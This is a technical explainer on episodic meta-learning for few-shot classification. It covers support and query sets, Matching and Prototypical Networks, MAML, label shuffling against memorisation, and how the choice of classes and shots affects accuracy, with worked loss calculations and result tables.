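# Episodic Meta-Learning for In-Context Adaptation: Training on m-Way k-Shot Episodes

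## What it means to train on episodes

Episodic meta-learning trains a neural network on many small classification problems so that it can solve a new one from a few labelled examples. It is part of the wider field of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which dates back to the 1980s and covers systems that get better at learning through experience with many tasks. Episodic training took its present form in 2016, in work on image recognition, and researchers have since applied it to text, audio and graphs.

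An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, with one output for each in its last layer, and it typically trains on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples per class. It cannot predict a class that is not on the list, and adding one usually means collecting more data and training again. With only two or three examples of the new class, that training tends to overfit, meaning the network fits those examples exactly but gets other members of the class wrong.

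A bicycle mechanic wants a program to sort photographs of three kinds of tyre valve. She gives it two labelled photographs of each kind, then asks it to classify ten unlabelled ones. The six labelled photographs are the *support set*, the ten unlabelled ones are the *queries*, and together they make one *episode*. This episode is 3-way 2-shot because it has three classes and two labelled examples of each. In general, an *m-way k-shot* episode (many papers write N-way K-shot) has a support set of m × k examples, and random guessing gets 1/m of the queries right on average. If the mechanic later wants to sort five kinds of brake pad using one labelled picture of each, that makes a 5-way 1-shot episode with no classes in common with the first.

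*Meta-training* simulates this situation. The trainer draws a few classes from a large labelled data set, sets aside some examples as support and others as queries, has the model predict the query labels, and adjusts the weights according to the errors. The trainer repeats this with other classes, often many thousands of times. The test uses episodes built from classes that never appeared in training. This set-up has hardly changed in a decade. *RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classifies text, images and audio with one shared network, still defines its episodes this way, with class numbers that have meaning only within a single episode.

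### Networks that learn with fixed weights

The idea predates the current vocabulary. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) started from 1990s work showing that a recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network feeds some of its own signals back into itself, so it can hold what it has learned about the current task in those signals while the weights encode the learning procedure. On this view, a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one, and ordinary gradient descent on the weights can improve it.

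On their account, ordinary training becomes meta-training when the data contain many examples of many functions rather than many examples of one. Their simplest data set had 100 sequences of 256 examples, each sequence generated by one of the sixteen possible functions of two true-or-false inputs. At every step the network received the two inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, since it could simply have copied the current answer to the output. After meta-training, the network's error jumped whenever a new function began and fell back within about ten steps.

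In a companion paper, *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) did the same with quadratic functions of two variables, each defined by six random coefficients. Their LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells and 5,373 weights, could approximate a new function after 35 examples. The other recurrent networks they tried failed even on an easier subset of the true-or-false functions.

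Fifteen years later, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) applied the method to images in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. Their network could write to and read from an external memory. They trained it on Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network received one image at a time, output a label, and then received the correct label along with the next image, so each drawing served first as a query and then as a support example. They shuffled the labels between episodes so that storing character-label pairs in the weights would be useless.

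After training on 100,000 five-class episodes, the network was tested with frozen weights on characters it had never seen. It labelled 82.8% correctly at a character's second appearance, 94.9% at the fifth and 98.1% at the tenth. People doing the same task, without taking notes or looking back at earlier images, reached 57.3%, 81.4% and 92.4%. A feed-forward network, which has no memory, stayed near the chance level of 20% however many examples it saw. This control confirms that information stored in the weights alone could not solve the task.

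### Matching Networks

The same year, a second group at Google DeepMind gave the method its lasting form. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) stated the principle that "test and train conditions must match". If a model will have to label queries from five classes given one example of each, it should be trained on problems of that kind, with different classes every time.

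Their classifier is a weighted vote. For a query $\hat{x}$ and a support set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i, \qquad a(\hat{x}, x_i) = \frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_i))}}{\sum_{j} e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_j))}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are neural networks, possibly the same one, that turn an image into a vector (an *embedding*). The function $c$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction, a softmax, converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. Each $y_i$ is a label, and the sum gives every class the combined weight of its support examples.

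As an invented example, suppose a photographed valve has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the two support pictures of the first kind, 0.2 and 0.1 to the second kind, and 0 and −0.1 to the third. The six weights then add up to 51% for the first kind, 27% for the second and 22% for the third, so the classifier picks the first. The probabilities are rather flat for such a clear case because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Later models often rescale the cosines. RepICL, for instance, divides them by a fixed constant called the temperature.

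This formula is not tied to particular classes, so a new support set gives a new classifier without any change to $f$ or $g$, and the number of classes can vary. However, every prediction uses every support example, so each training step takes more computation as the support set grows.

The training objective, in slightly simplified notation, is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{C}\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{S,\,Q \,\mid\, C}\;\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \ln p_{\theta}(y \mid x, S)\Big]$$

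It is easiest to read from the outside in:

- $\theta$ stands for all the weights of $f$ and $g$, and training looks for the values that make $J(\theta)$ as large as possible.
- $C$ is a small set of classes drawn at random, such as {cats, dogs}.
- $S$ is a support set and $Q$ a batch of queries, both drawn from the classes in $C$.
- $p_{\theta}(y \mid x, S)$ is the probability that the vote gives to the correct label $y$ of a query $x$, given the support set. In the valve example it is 0.51, if the first kind is correct, and its natural logarithm is about −0.67. A perfect prediction would score 0.
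- The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages, over draws of classes and over draws of examples from them.

The objective scores only the query predictions, which are conditioned on the support set. To raise that score across many different draws of $C$, the model must learn embeddings in which members of the same class lie close together, even for classes it has not yet seen.

On Omniglot, with five unseen characters and one drawing of each, Matching Networks labelled 98.1% of queries correctly. The main comparison was an ordinary classifier trained on the same characters. Vinyals and colleagues took the features from its last hidden layer and gave each query the label of the nearest support example, which scored 80.0%. A Siamese network, which learns from pairs of images whether they show the same character, reached 96.7% without any episodes, so learning to compare images seems to account for most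 of the gain. Matching Networks had a wider lead over the Siamese network with twenty characters, at 93.8% against 88.0%.

Vinyals and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, miniImageNet, which is still in use. It has 100 classes of everyday objects from the large ImageNet collection, with 600 small colour photographs of each. They used 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. In 5-way 1-shot episodes, where chance is 20%, Matching Networks scored 41.2%, against 36.6% for nearest-neighbour matching on the ordinary classifier's features. With five examples per class, the scores were 56.2% and 46.0%. The advantage was modest, and it disappeared when the test classes were all breeds of dog. Matching Networks did worse on a language version of the task, in which the model had to match a sentence with a missing word to one of five others. It scored 32.4% with one example per word, while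 a language model that had seen all the words in training scored 72.8%.

These figures are now history, though how far the field has moved depends on what a model may bring to the test. With a small network trained from scratch on miniImageNet, progress has been slow. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 52.8% at 5-way 1-shot, up from 48.3% for a standard network under the same conditions. (Its 1-shot models trained on 30-way episodes for a 5-way test, so practice no longer follows the matching rule to the letter.)

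Accuracy is much higher with a large pretrained encoder. In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) reach 98.8% with a transformer called TAIL, compared with 88.2% for a linear classifier fitted to each support set on the same encoder's features. But TAIL's meta-training data include ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet's classes, so the test no longer measures how a model performs on unfamiliar classes. Woerner and colleagues count it as an "in-domain" test.

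### Three ways to use a support set

Matching Networks needed no further training on a new problem. Other methods do, and the differences matter for cost as well as accuracy.

*Fine-tuning* continues ordinary training on the support set itself. With five labelled images this risks overfitting, although in the 2016 experiments it still raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy on Omniglot from 80.0% to as much as 86.0%. Woerner and colleagues note that every new task requires another round of training, and that returning to a task later requires storing a separate set of weights for it.

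*Gradient-based meta-learning* keeps the fine-tuning step but prepares the network for it. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML; Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) learns starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few gradient steps on the support set (for one step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$) give a network that does well on the queries. Each round of meta-training computes the query loss at the adapted weights $\theta'$ and uses it to update $\theta$, so training optimises the result of fine-tuning.

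A network that *reads the support set as input* takes in the labelled examples and the query together and makes its prediction in one forward pass, without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, and the recurrent networks of 2001, the memory-augmented network and Matching Networks all use it.

Episodic methods differ in how much of the learning procedure a person specifies by hand. Woerner and colleagues call a method *algorithm-explicit* when its designer specifies the step from support set to classifier, as in MAML's gradient steps or a nearest-neighbour rule. In an *algorithm-implicit* method, a trained network $g_\theta(S, x)$ maps the support set and the query directly to a label, and whatever learning rule it follows is encoded in $\theta$. By this definition, the simplest Matching Network is closer to the explicit side, since the vote is fixed by hand and only the embeddings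 are learned. They describe a plausible trade-off in which a hand-written rule helps when meta-training data are scarce but hinders adaptation when the new task differs a lot from the old ones, while an implicit learner needs many more tasks to train on.

### In-context learning with and without episodes

Most people know in-context learning from language models, which nobody deliberately trained to do it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given solved examples of a task in its prompt, usually between 10 and 100, it could often solve a new one without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

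Brown and colleagues described pretraining as the outer loop of a meta-learning process and in-context learning as its inner loop, and linked this to the work of 2001 and 2016. The range of tasks was implicit in the pretraining text. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot to study why in-context learning can appear in models that were not explicitly trained for it. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by a query. Unlike in episodic training, each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore recall the query's label from its weights (*in-weights learning*) or, when the query's class appeared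 in the sequence, look the label up there.

They tested the two separately, using unseen characters with randomly assigned labels for in-context learning and familiar characters absent from the context for in-weights learning. In-context learning grew stronger when training sequences were "bursty", meaning the same class appeared several times close together, and when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Natural language has both properties. The same changes weakened in-weights learning, and in some runs the model used the context at first but relied more on its weights later in training. The model did well at both kinds of learning only when class frequencies were skewed, roughly as word frequencies are.

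Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never acquired in-context learning from these data. Yet two decades earlier, an LSTM had learned quadratic functions in context after being trained specifically to do so. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that deliberate training can give a network an ability it would not develop by accident.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, doubt that the line between the two kinds is sharp. They propose that any sequence data in which earlier items help to predict later ones will train some form of in-context learning, from resolving pronouns to following instructions. Few-shot classification is then one narrow case. This seems right as a description of what training rewards. But training on ordinary text only sometimes rewards a model for using the context, because a stored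 fact often works just as well. In an episode with unseen classes and reshuffled labels, the model can find the answer only in the support set.

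## Building one episode and computing its loss

Building an episode takes three random draws: one for the classes, one for the examples of each class, and one for the labels that the classes will carry. Training repeats these draws in a loop like this:

1. Divide the classes into a training group, a validation group and a test group. Do this once, at the start.
2. Draw m classes at random from the training group.
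3. From each of them, draw k + q different examples. The first k go into the support set and the other q become queries.
4. Give the m classes the labels 1 to m in a random order. Support examples and queries of the same class get the same label.
5. Run the model on the labelled support set and on the queries without their labels. It returns a probability for each label.
6. Compute the loss on the queries only.
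7. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then go back to step 2.

The loss in step 6 is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{mq}\sum_{(x,\,c)} \ln p_\theta\big(\pi(c) \mid x, S\big)$$

where the sum runs over the queries, $c$ is the true class of query $x$, and $\pi(c)$ is the label that step 4 gave to that class. This is the Matching Networks objective with the sign reversed and an average in place of the sum. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

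Training often averages the loss over a few episodes before each update. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) used four episodes per update for miniImageNet and sixteen for Omniglot. Testing runs steps 2 to 5 on the test classes, keeps the trained weights fixed between episodes, and averages the accuracy over many episodes. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) tested every method on the same 1,024 episodes so that no method could benefit from a lucky draw.

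### Splitting by class

Step 1 holds back whole classes for the test, whereas ordinary machine learning holds back some examples of every class. The lecture slides *Meta-Learning* (Downey, 2026) give the miniImageNet split as 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 20 for the final test.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops on classes held out of training, using 5-way 1-shot problems from the full ImageNet collection. Their model scored 97.0% on classes it had trained on and 93.2% on 118 random held-out classes. When they held out all the dog breeds instead, it scored 96.4% on the training classes and 58.8% on the dogs. Testing only on training classes would have missed this larger gap, though novelty probably does not explain all of it, since dog breeds are also harder to tell apart than random objects.

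The support set and the queries must not overlap either. If the same photograph appears in both, the model can find the label by matching identical pictures, without learning what the members of a class have in common. Vinyals and colleagues left very rare words out of their language task because a word that occurs in only one sentence would have put that sentence in both the support set and the queries.

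### A loss worked by hand

This example uses a 3-way 2-shot episode in which the encoder maps each picture to a unit vector in the plane, so an angle specifies the vector. The support examples of class A lie at 0° and 10°, those of B at 90° and 100°, and those of C at 200° and 210°. The query lies at 20° and belongs to A.

The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute the vote, Matching Networks raises e to the power of each cosine and divides each result by the sum of the results, which here is 8.575.

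| Support example | Cosine with query | e to that power | Share of the vote | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | 0.940 | 2.559 | 0.298 | −0.190 |
| A, 10° | 0.985 | 2.677 | 0.312 | −0.199 |
| B, 90° | 0.342 | 1.408 | 0.164 | +0.164 |
| B, 100° | 0.174 | 1.190 | 0.139 | +0.139 |
| C, 200° | −1.000 | 0.368 | 0.043 | +0.043 |
| C, 210° | −0.985 | 0.374 | 0.044 | +0.044 |

Adding up the shares gives about 0.61 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.09 for C. The loss is −ln 0.61, or about 0.49. A model that put a third of the probability on each class would have a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

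The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to each cosine. For an example of a wrong class, the slope equals its share $a_i$. For an example of the right class, it is $a_i - a_i/p_A$, where $p_A = 0.61$ is the total share of class A. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the query's similarity to the two A examples and lowers its similarity to the others. Most of the push away from the wrong classes applies to B, because C already lies almost opposite the query and has a small share of the vote.

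If the query were the only vector that could move, it would turn back towards A. At 10° its loss would be 0.44. About three quarters of the initial gradient comes from the B examples, because the cosine between two nearly parallel vectors barely changes as one of them turns. In a real network, the gradient changes the encoder's weights, which shifts the embedding of every picture, including pictures of classes outside this episode. The next episode uses other classes to update the same weights, so the changes that last tend to be those that help many classes.

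The loss in this example cannot fall below about 0.24. It reaches that value when both A vectors point in the same direction as the query and the other four point in the opposite direction, which gives A 79% of the vote. Dividing the cosines by a temperature of 0.1 gives A 99.9% of the vote, even with the original six vectors.

### Scoring the queries only

The usual reason for leaving support labels out of the loss is that they are part of the input, so a model could predict them by copying. Designs differ in how many queries they score. Chan and colleagues scored a single query at the end of each sequence. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, scored every position. Their transformer receives each image before its label, so it predicts the tenth image's label from the nine labelled images before it. Each sequence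 therefore provides many predictions to score, although the first can only be a guess.

Training the model to reproduce its support examples may still help. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) studied episodes in which a model sees 14 examples of a made-up language and must translate new phrases. The standard recipe for this task adds a second loss for reproducing the support examples. Without that loss, a transformer's accuracy on new phrases fell from 95% to 69%, and it could no longer reproduce all of the support examples. Each version was trained only once, and the task requires whole output sequences, so the result may not carry over to choosing one label out of five. But it suggests that the extra loss could help a model that reads its support set poorly.

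### Why the labels change every episode

The choice of labels doesn't affect the loss in the worked example. If A had label 3 and B had label 1, the loss would still be 0.49, because the vote computes the shares before using the labels. Many other models do depend on the labels. A transformer may take them as part of its prompt, and MAML's network has one output for each label. If cats always had label 1 and dogs label 2, such a model could learn to recognise cats and dogs without using the support set.

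Random labels rule this out, and a short calculation shows why. For a given query, a model that ignores the support set has to output the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ whatever the labels happen to be in this episode. Each label is the correct one in a fraction 1/m of episodes, so the model's average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p_j \;\geq\; \ln m$$

with equality only when every $p_j$ is 1/m. In a 3-way episode it can do no better than 1.10 on average, however well it knows the classes. With fixed labels the same model could bring its training loss down to zero.

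Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained Matching Networks to learn the name of an object from one picture. They randomly reassigned the labels after every update and called this "a critical step" because it stops the network from learning a consistent link between a category and a label. Reassigning labels should make no difference to the simplest Matching Network, as the worked example shows. But their version also passed the support set through an LSTM one example at a time. If each class had always kept the same place in that sequence, the network could perhaps have learned the places instead.

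### What happens when the labels stay fixed

Yin and colleagues produced the failure on purpose by giving every training class a permanent label. On Omniglot, they divided the 1,200 training characters among 20 labels, with 60 characters per label. On miniImageNet, they divided the 64 training classes among five labels, with 12 or 13 classes per label. For each episode they drew one class at random for each label, so the combination of classes varied but each class kept its label. They then trained MAML, which takes a few gradient steps on each support set.

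The table gives their results. The second column is MAML's accuracy on training queries before it takes any gradient steps on the support set. At that point, a model that relies on the support set should be at chance, which is 5% on Omniglot and 20% on miniImageNet.

| Problem | MAML before using the support set, training classes | MAML, new classes | MAML with Yin and colleagues' penalty, new classes |
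|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 99.2% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 45.1% | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 99.4% | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 21.0% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

In the 1-shot problems, MAML had learned which character or object has which label, and it labelled almost every training query correctly without any support examples. This knowledge was useless on new classes, and the model had little training in adapting to them. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as $I(\hat{y}; S \mid x, \theta) = 0$, meaning that once the query and the weights are known, the prediction carries no information about the support set.

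The 5-shot rows are harder to interpret. On Omniglot, the 45.1% average has a standard deviation of 38.9 points across runs, so some runs probably memorised the labels and others did not. On miniImageNet, the starting weights performed at chance, yet the penalty still added 12 points, so it must do something besides preventing memorisation.

The penalty rests on the idea that a network which stores the answers to all the training problems needs more information in its weights than one which reads them from the support set. Yin and colleagues replace each penalised weight with a normal distribution that has a learned mean and variance, and they minimise

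$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the learned distribution of the weights, $r$ is a fixed standard normal distribution, and the second term measures how far $q$ has moved from $r$. The further it moves, the more the weights can store. The penalty covers only the weights that do not change when the model adapts to a support set. If $\beta$ is too small, the model memorises, and if it is too large, the network cannot store enough to do the task at all. On miniImageNet the penalty kept MAML from failing but gave only a small gain over a simple baseline. MAML with the penalty scored 43.6% on the 1-shot problem, against 41.1% for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier.

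Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, separated the effects of shuffling labels and mixing classes by training on three versions of miniImageNet. The first version sorted the training classes into permanent groups of five with permanent labels. The second kept the groups but shuffled the labels within them. The third drew a new set of five classes for every episode, as in the procedure above. MAML scored 30.2%, 42.7% and 46.0% respectively on 5-way 1-shot problems, so most of its gain came from shuffling the labels.

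Matching Networks scored 33.8%, 33.8% and 39.8%. Prototypical Networks, which compare a query with the average embedding of each class, scored 32.5%, 32.5% and 37.2%. Shuffling did not change the scores of these two methods, as expected from how the vote is calculated, but new combinations of classes improved them too.

Fixed labels do not always cause this failure. On 5-way Omniglot, MAML reached 98.1% in the first version and 98.7% in the third, when Rajendran and colleagues stopped training early. Yin and colleagues' 7.8% came from a harder, 20-way problem. On miniImageNet, the random seed determined whether a run with fixed labels ignored the support set or used it in a way that worked only for the training classes.

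Occasional relabelling gives weaker protection. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analysed a simple model that learns two labels for a fixed set of $P$ items. In each sequence every item's label flips with probability $\epsilon$, and the model must give the label shown in that sequence. At the start of training, the ratio between how fast the model learns to look labels up and how fast it learns to recall them is

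$$\frac{P\,\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how much of the relevant example survives in the model's memory until the query arrives. The pull towards recall is proportional to 1 − 2ε. Flipping 10% of the labels still leaves 80% of it, and it disappears only when the labels are completely random.

The formula also shows that architecture affects how long the memorising phase lasts. Tong and colleagues were studying state-space models, which compress their input into a fixed-size memory where older items fade. If the fading is strong, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the model can stay in the memorising phase for a very long time before it learns to look labels up. Chan and colleagues found a similar gradation in transformers, where in-context learning was stronger when each character could take more labels from one sequence to the next.

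Some problems have no labels to shuffle. In Yin and colleagues' main example, a model estimates an object's angle relative to a reference position that differs from object to object. With only 50 training objects, a network can memorise all the reference positions. Ordinary MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39 on new objects, and their penalty reduced it to 2.26. Standard remedies for overfitting did not solve the problem. In a second type of network, weight decay reduced the error only from 8.48 to 6.86, while their penalty reduced it to 2.89.

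Rajendran and colleagues found a simpler remedy that works like relabelling. For each task, they added one random offset to all the angles in both the support set and the queries, so the model could infer it only from the support set. Together with removing MAML's penalty on large weights, this cut the error to 2.34, about as good as Yin and colleagues' result. For classification with fixed labels, *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) proposes another penalty, which raised accuracy on Omniglot by about 36%. Shuffling labels, where possible, is much easier because it adds no setting to tune.

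### Counting the episodes

The original miniImageNet split has 80 training classes, and the number of ways to choose five of them is

$$\binom{80}{5} = 24{,}040{,}016$$

Each set of five classes can be labelled in 120 different orders. With 600 photographs per class, each set also gives about 78 trillion different 1-shot support sets. A run of 100,000 episodes would use less than half a per cent of the possible sets of five classes.

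All these episodes come from the same 80 classes and 48,000 photographs. In a run of 100,000 episodes, each class appears about 6,250 times. With one support example and 15 queries per class, each photograph appears about 167 times, and each of the 3,160 possible pairs of classes appears together about 316 times. The encoder can become very good at separating these classes using features that don't help with new ones. The sample size for judging how well it will handle an unseen class is closer to 80, the number of classes, than to 24 million, the number of possible five-class sets.

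In Yin and colleagues' miniImageNet experiment, each class had a fixed label and each episode drew one class per label. This allowed 342,732 different class sets, but MAML still memorised the labels because there were only 64 classes to learn. Assigning labels at random in each episode prevents this memorisation without adding any classes. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that overfitting to the training tasks remains a problem even though label shuffling is now standard. One response is to rotate all the images of a class by a large angle and treat the result as a new class.

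Kumar and colleagues tested whether having so many possible class sets helps. They trained six methods on the usual random episodes and on a handful of class sets repeated throughout training, with fresh images and shuffled labels. The repeated sets gave similar accuracy, though the usual sampling had a statistically significant advantage in some comparisons. So most of the 24 million combinations seem to add little, though the variety of the classes themselves may still help.

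The number of tasks matters more when each one looks different to the model. Kirsch and colleagues made thousands of tasks out of ten handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random linear map and permuting the labels. Each task kept its own scramble and label order, so a model could recognise the scramble and recall the labels that went with it. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them this way, and its accuracy did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which training task it was facing. The model needed at least 8,192 tasks before it could learn from examples under scrambles it had never seen. Drawing label orders from a short fixed list is therefore not enough to make the model learn from the examples if the query reveals which order applies.

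Willkomm and colleagues found that their language episodes were also less varied than they seemed, even though each has a newly generated grammar. Of the 200 grammars in the standard validation set, 178 used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training, and only one contained a new type. The transformer scored 95% on that set, which mostly shows that it can attach new words to familiar structures. Its accuracy was 0% when they tested it on a rule simpler than any in training, one that outputs a single argument once.

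## Choosing the classes, the examples and the data sources

Under the matching rule of 2016, training episodes should resemble test episodes. Later experiments support this for the number of examples per class but not for the number of classes. The rule also does not specify which classes should appear together or which data sets they should come from.

### How many classes per episode

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified Matching Networks by comparing the query with one vector per class instead of with every support example. This vector, the class's *prototype*, is the average embedding of its k support examples. The model turns squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities:

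$$c_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_{j,i}), \qquad p(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x) - c_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-\lVert f(x) - c_{j'}\rVert^2}}$$

In the earlier 3-way 2-shot episode, the query is at 20° and the prototypes are at 5°, 95° and 205°. The squared distances are 0.07, 1.48 and 3.98, which give class A 79% of the probability, B 19% and C 2%. The cosine vote gave A only 61%. With one example per class, each prototype is that class's example, and the method is the same as Matching Networks if both use the same distance.

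On miniImageNet, with 20-way 5-shot training, squared Euclidean distance gave 68.2% accuracy and cosine similarity gave 51.5%. Snell and colleagues point out that the average is the best single representative of a group under squared distance, but not under cosine. The narrow range of an unscaled cosine probably also contributed to the gap. In a 20-way 1-shot episode, it limits the correct class to 28% of the probability, however good the embeddings are.

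They then varied the number of classes per training episode and always tested on 5-way miniImageNet problems. The number of examples per class was the same in training and testing.

| Classes per training episode | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 48.3% | 67.5% |
| 15 | 48.6% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 68.2% |
| 25 | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| 30 | 49.4% | 66.8% |

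Most of the gain comes from going from five classes to ten. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points, so most of the differences beyond ten classes are too small to interpret.

Snell and colleagues conjecture that training with more classes per episode forces the network to make finer distinctions. But a larger episode also contains more queries (450 with 30 classes, against 75 with five), so each update averages over more images. *Semi-Supervised and Active Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2017) reports a smaller benefit from more classes after tuning the learning rate separately for each number of classes. In one Omniglot comparison with 300 queries per episode, training on 60 classes with five queries each gave 96.0% accuracy on 20-way 1-shot problems, while training on 20 classes with 15 queries each gave 95.4%. The extra classes themselves therefore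 seem to help a little.

### How many examples per class

Snell and colleagues found that it is usually best to use the same number of examples in training as in testing. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, measured the cost of a mismatch. These are their results for Prototypical Networks with a small four-layer network on 5-way miniImageNet problems:

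| Examples per class in training | Tested with 1 | Tested with 5 | Tested with 10 | Average over 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 67.2% | 72.4% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 49.4% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 65.8% |

A model trained with ten examples loses nine points when given only one, while a model trained with one example loses fewer than four when given ten.

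Cao and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on accuracy. Take an episode with two classes, a and b, and a query x from class a. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the prototypes, the model is right when

$$\alpha = \lVert\phi(x) - z_b\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(x) - z_a\rVert^2$$

is positive, because the query then lies closer to its own prototype. They assume that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution around a class mean, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for every class. This spread within a class is noise. The signal is $\Sigma$, the covariance of the class means, which grows as the classes move apart.

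A prototype averages k examples, so its own noise is only $\Sigma_c/k$. The query adds $\Sigma_c$, which makes the noise in the difference between them $(1 + 1/k)\,\Sigma_c$. The factor in front is 2 with one example, 1.2 with five and 1.1 with ten. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity whose average is positive and large compared with its spread is seldom negative. Applied to $\alpha$, this gives a bound on the accuracy R, averaged over episodes:

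$$R \;\geq\; \frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2}{8\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2) + 16\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4}$$

Here Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the class means. (The theorem as printed leaves $\Sigma$ out of the middle term, but the lemma behind the theorem includes it.) The number of examples appears only next to the noise. Suppose, for example, that the embeddings have 60 independent dimensions, the class means are normally distributed, and there is as much variance within classes as between them. The bound is then 77% with one example, 86% with five and 87% with ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few examples.

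To explain the mismatch with this bound, Cao and colleagues assume, without proof, that meta-training changes the embedding roughly as if it were raising the bound. Training with one example per class then puts more weight on reducing noise, while training with ten puts more on separating the classes. A model trained with ten examples per class keeps a fairly noisy embedding, and testing it with one raises the noise factor from 1.1 to 2. A model trained with one example per class already has little noise in its embedding, so extra examples help it less.

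Their measurements fit this account. As the number of training examples rose, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance fell on three data sets and with two networks. The embeddings also spread over more dimensions. Learning theory suggests the second result, because prototypes give a flat boundary between classes, and placing one takes more examples in a space with more dimensions.

Users often cannot know in advance how many examples will be available. Cao and colleagues tried drawing k at random for each training episode. Across three data sets and two networks, the random-k model had a better average than the fixed-k models in four of six comparisons and was within 0.1 points of the best in the other two, although Cao and colleagues called the results mediocre. *Semi-Supervised and Active Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Networks* reports that varying k between 1 and 5 makes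 the model less sensitive to the number of test examples.

Cao and colleagues' own remedy is a linear map, computed after training, that keeps the 60 directions in which the class means differ most, with a slight penalty for noise. It raised the average in the table to 66.6%. They tuned its settings on miniImageNet, but with the same settings it also beat random k by about a point on tieredImageNet, a different subset of ImageNet.

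### Random classes or similar ones

Five classes drawn at random usually have little in common, which makes most episodes fairly easy. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 118 breeds of dog, yet five randomly drawn classes are all dogs in only about one of every 47,000 episodes.

This may explain why episodic training did not help Vinyals and colleagues on dog breeds. They took Inception, an ordinary image classifier trained on every ImageNet class except the test classes, and trained it further on random 5-way 1-shot episodes. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 93.2% on random held-out classes but fell from 59.8% to 58.8% on the dogs. The photographs were clear enough to tell the breeds apart, since an Inception model trained on all the classes, including the dogs, could distinguish five breeds about 99% of the time.

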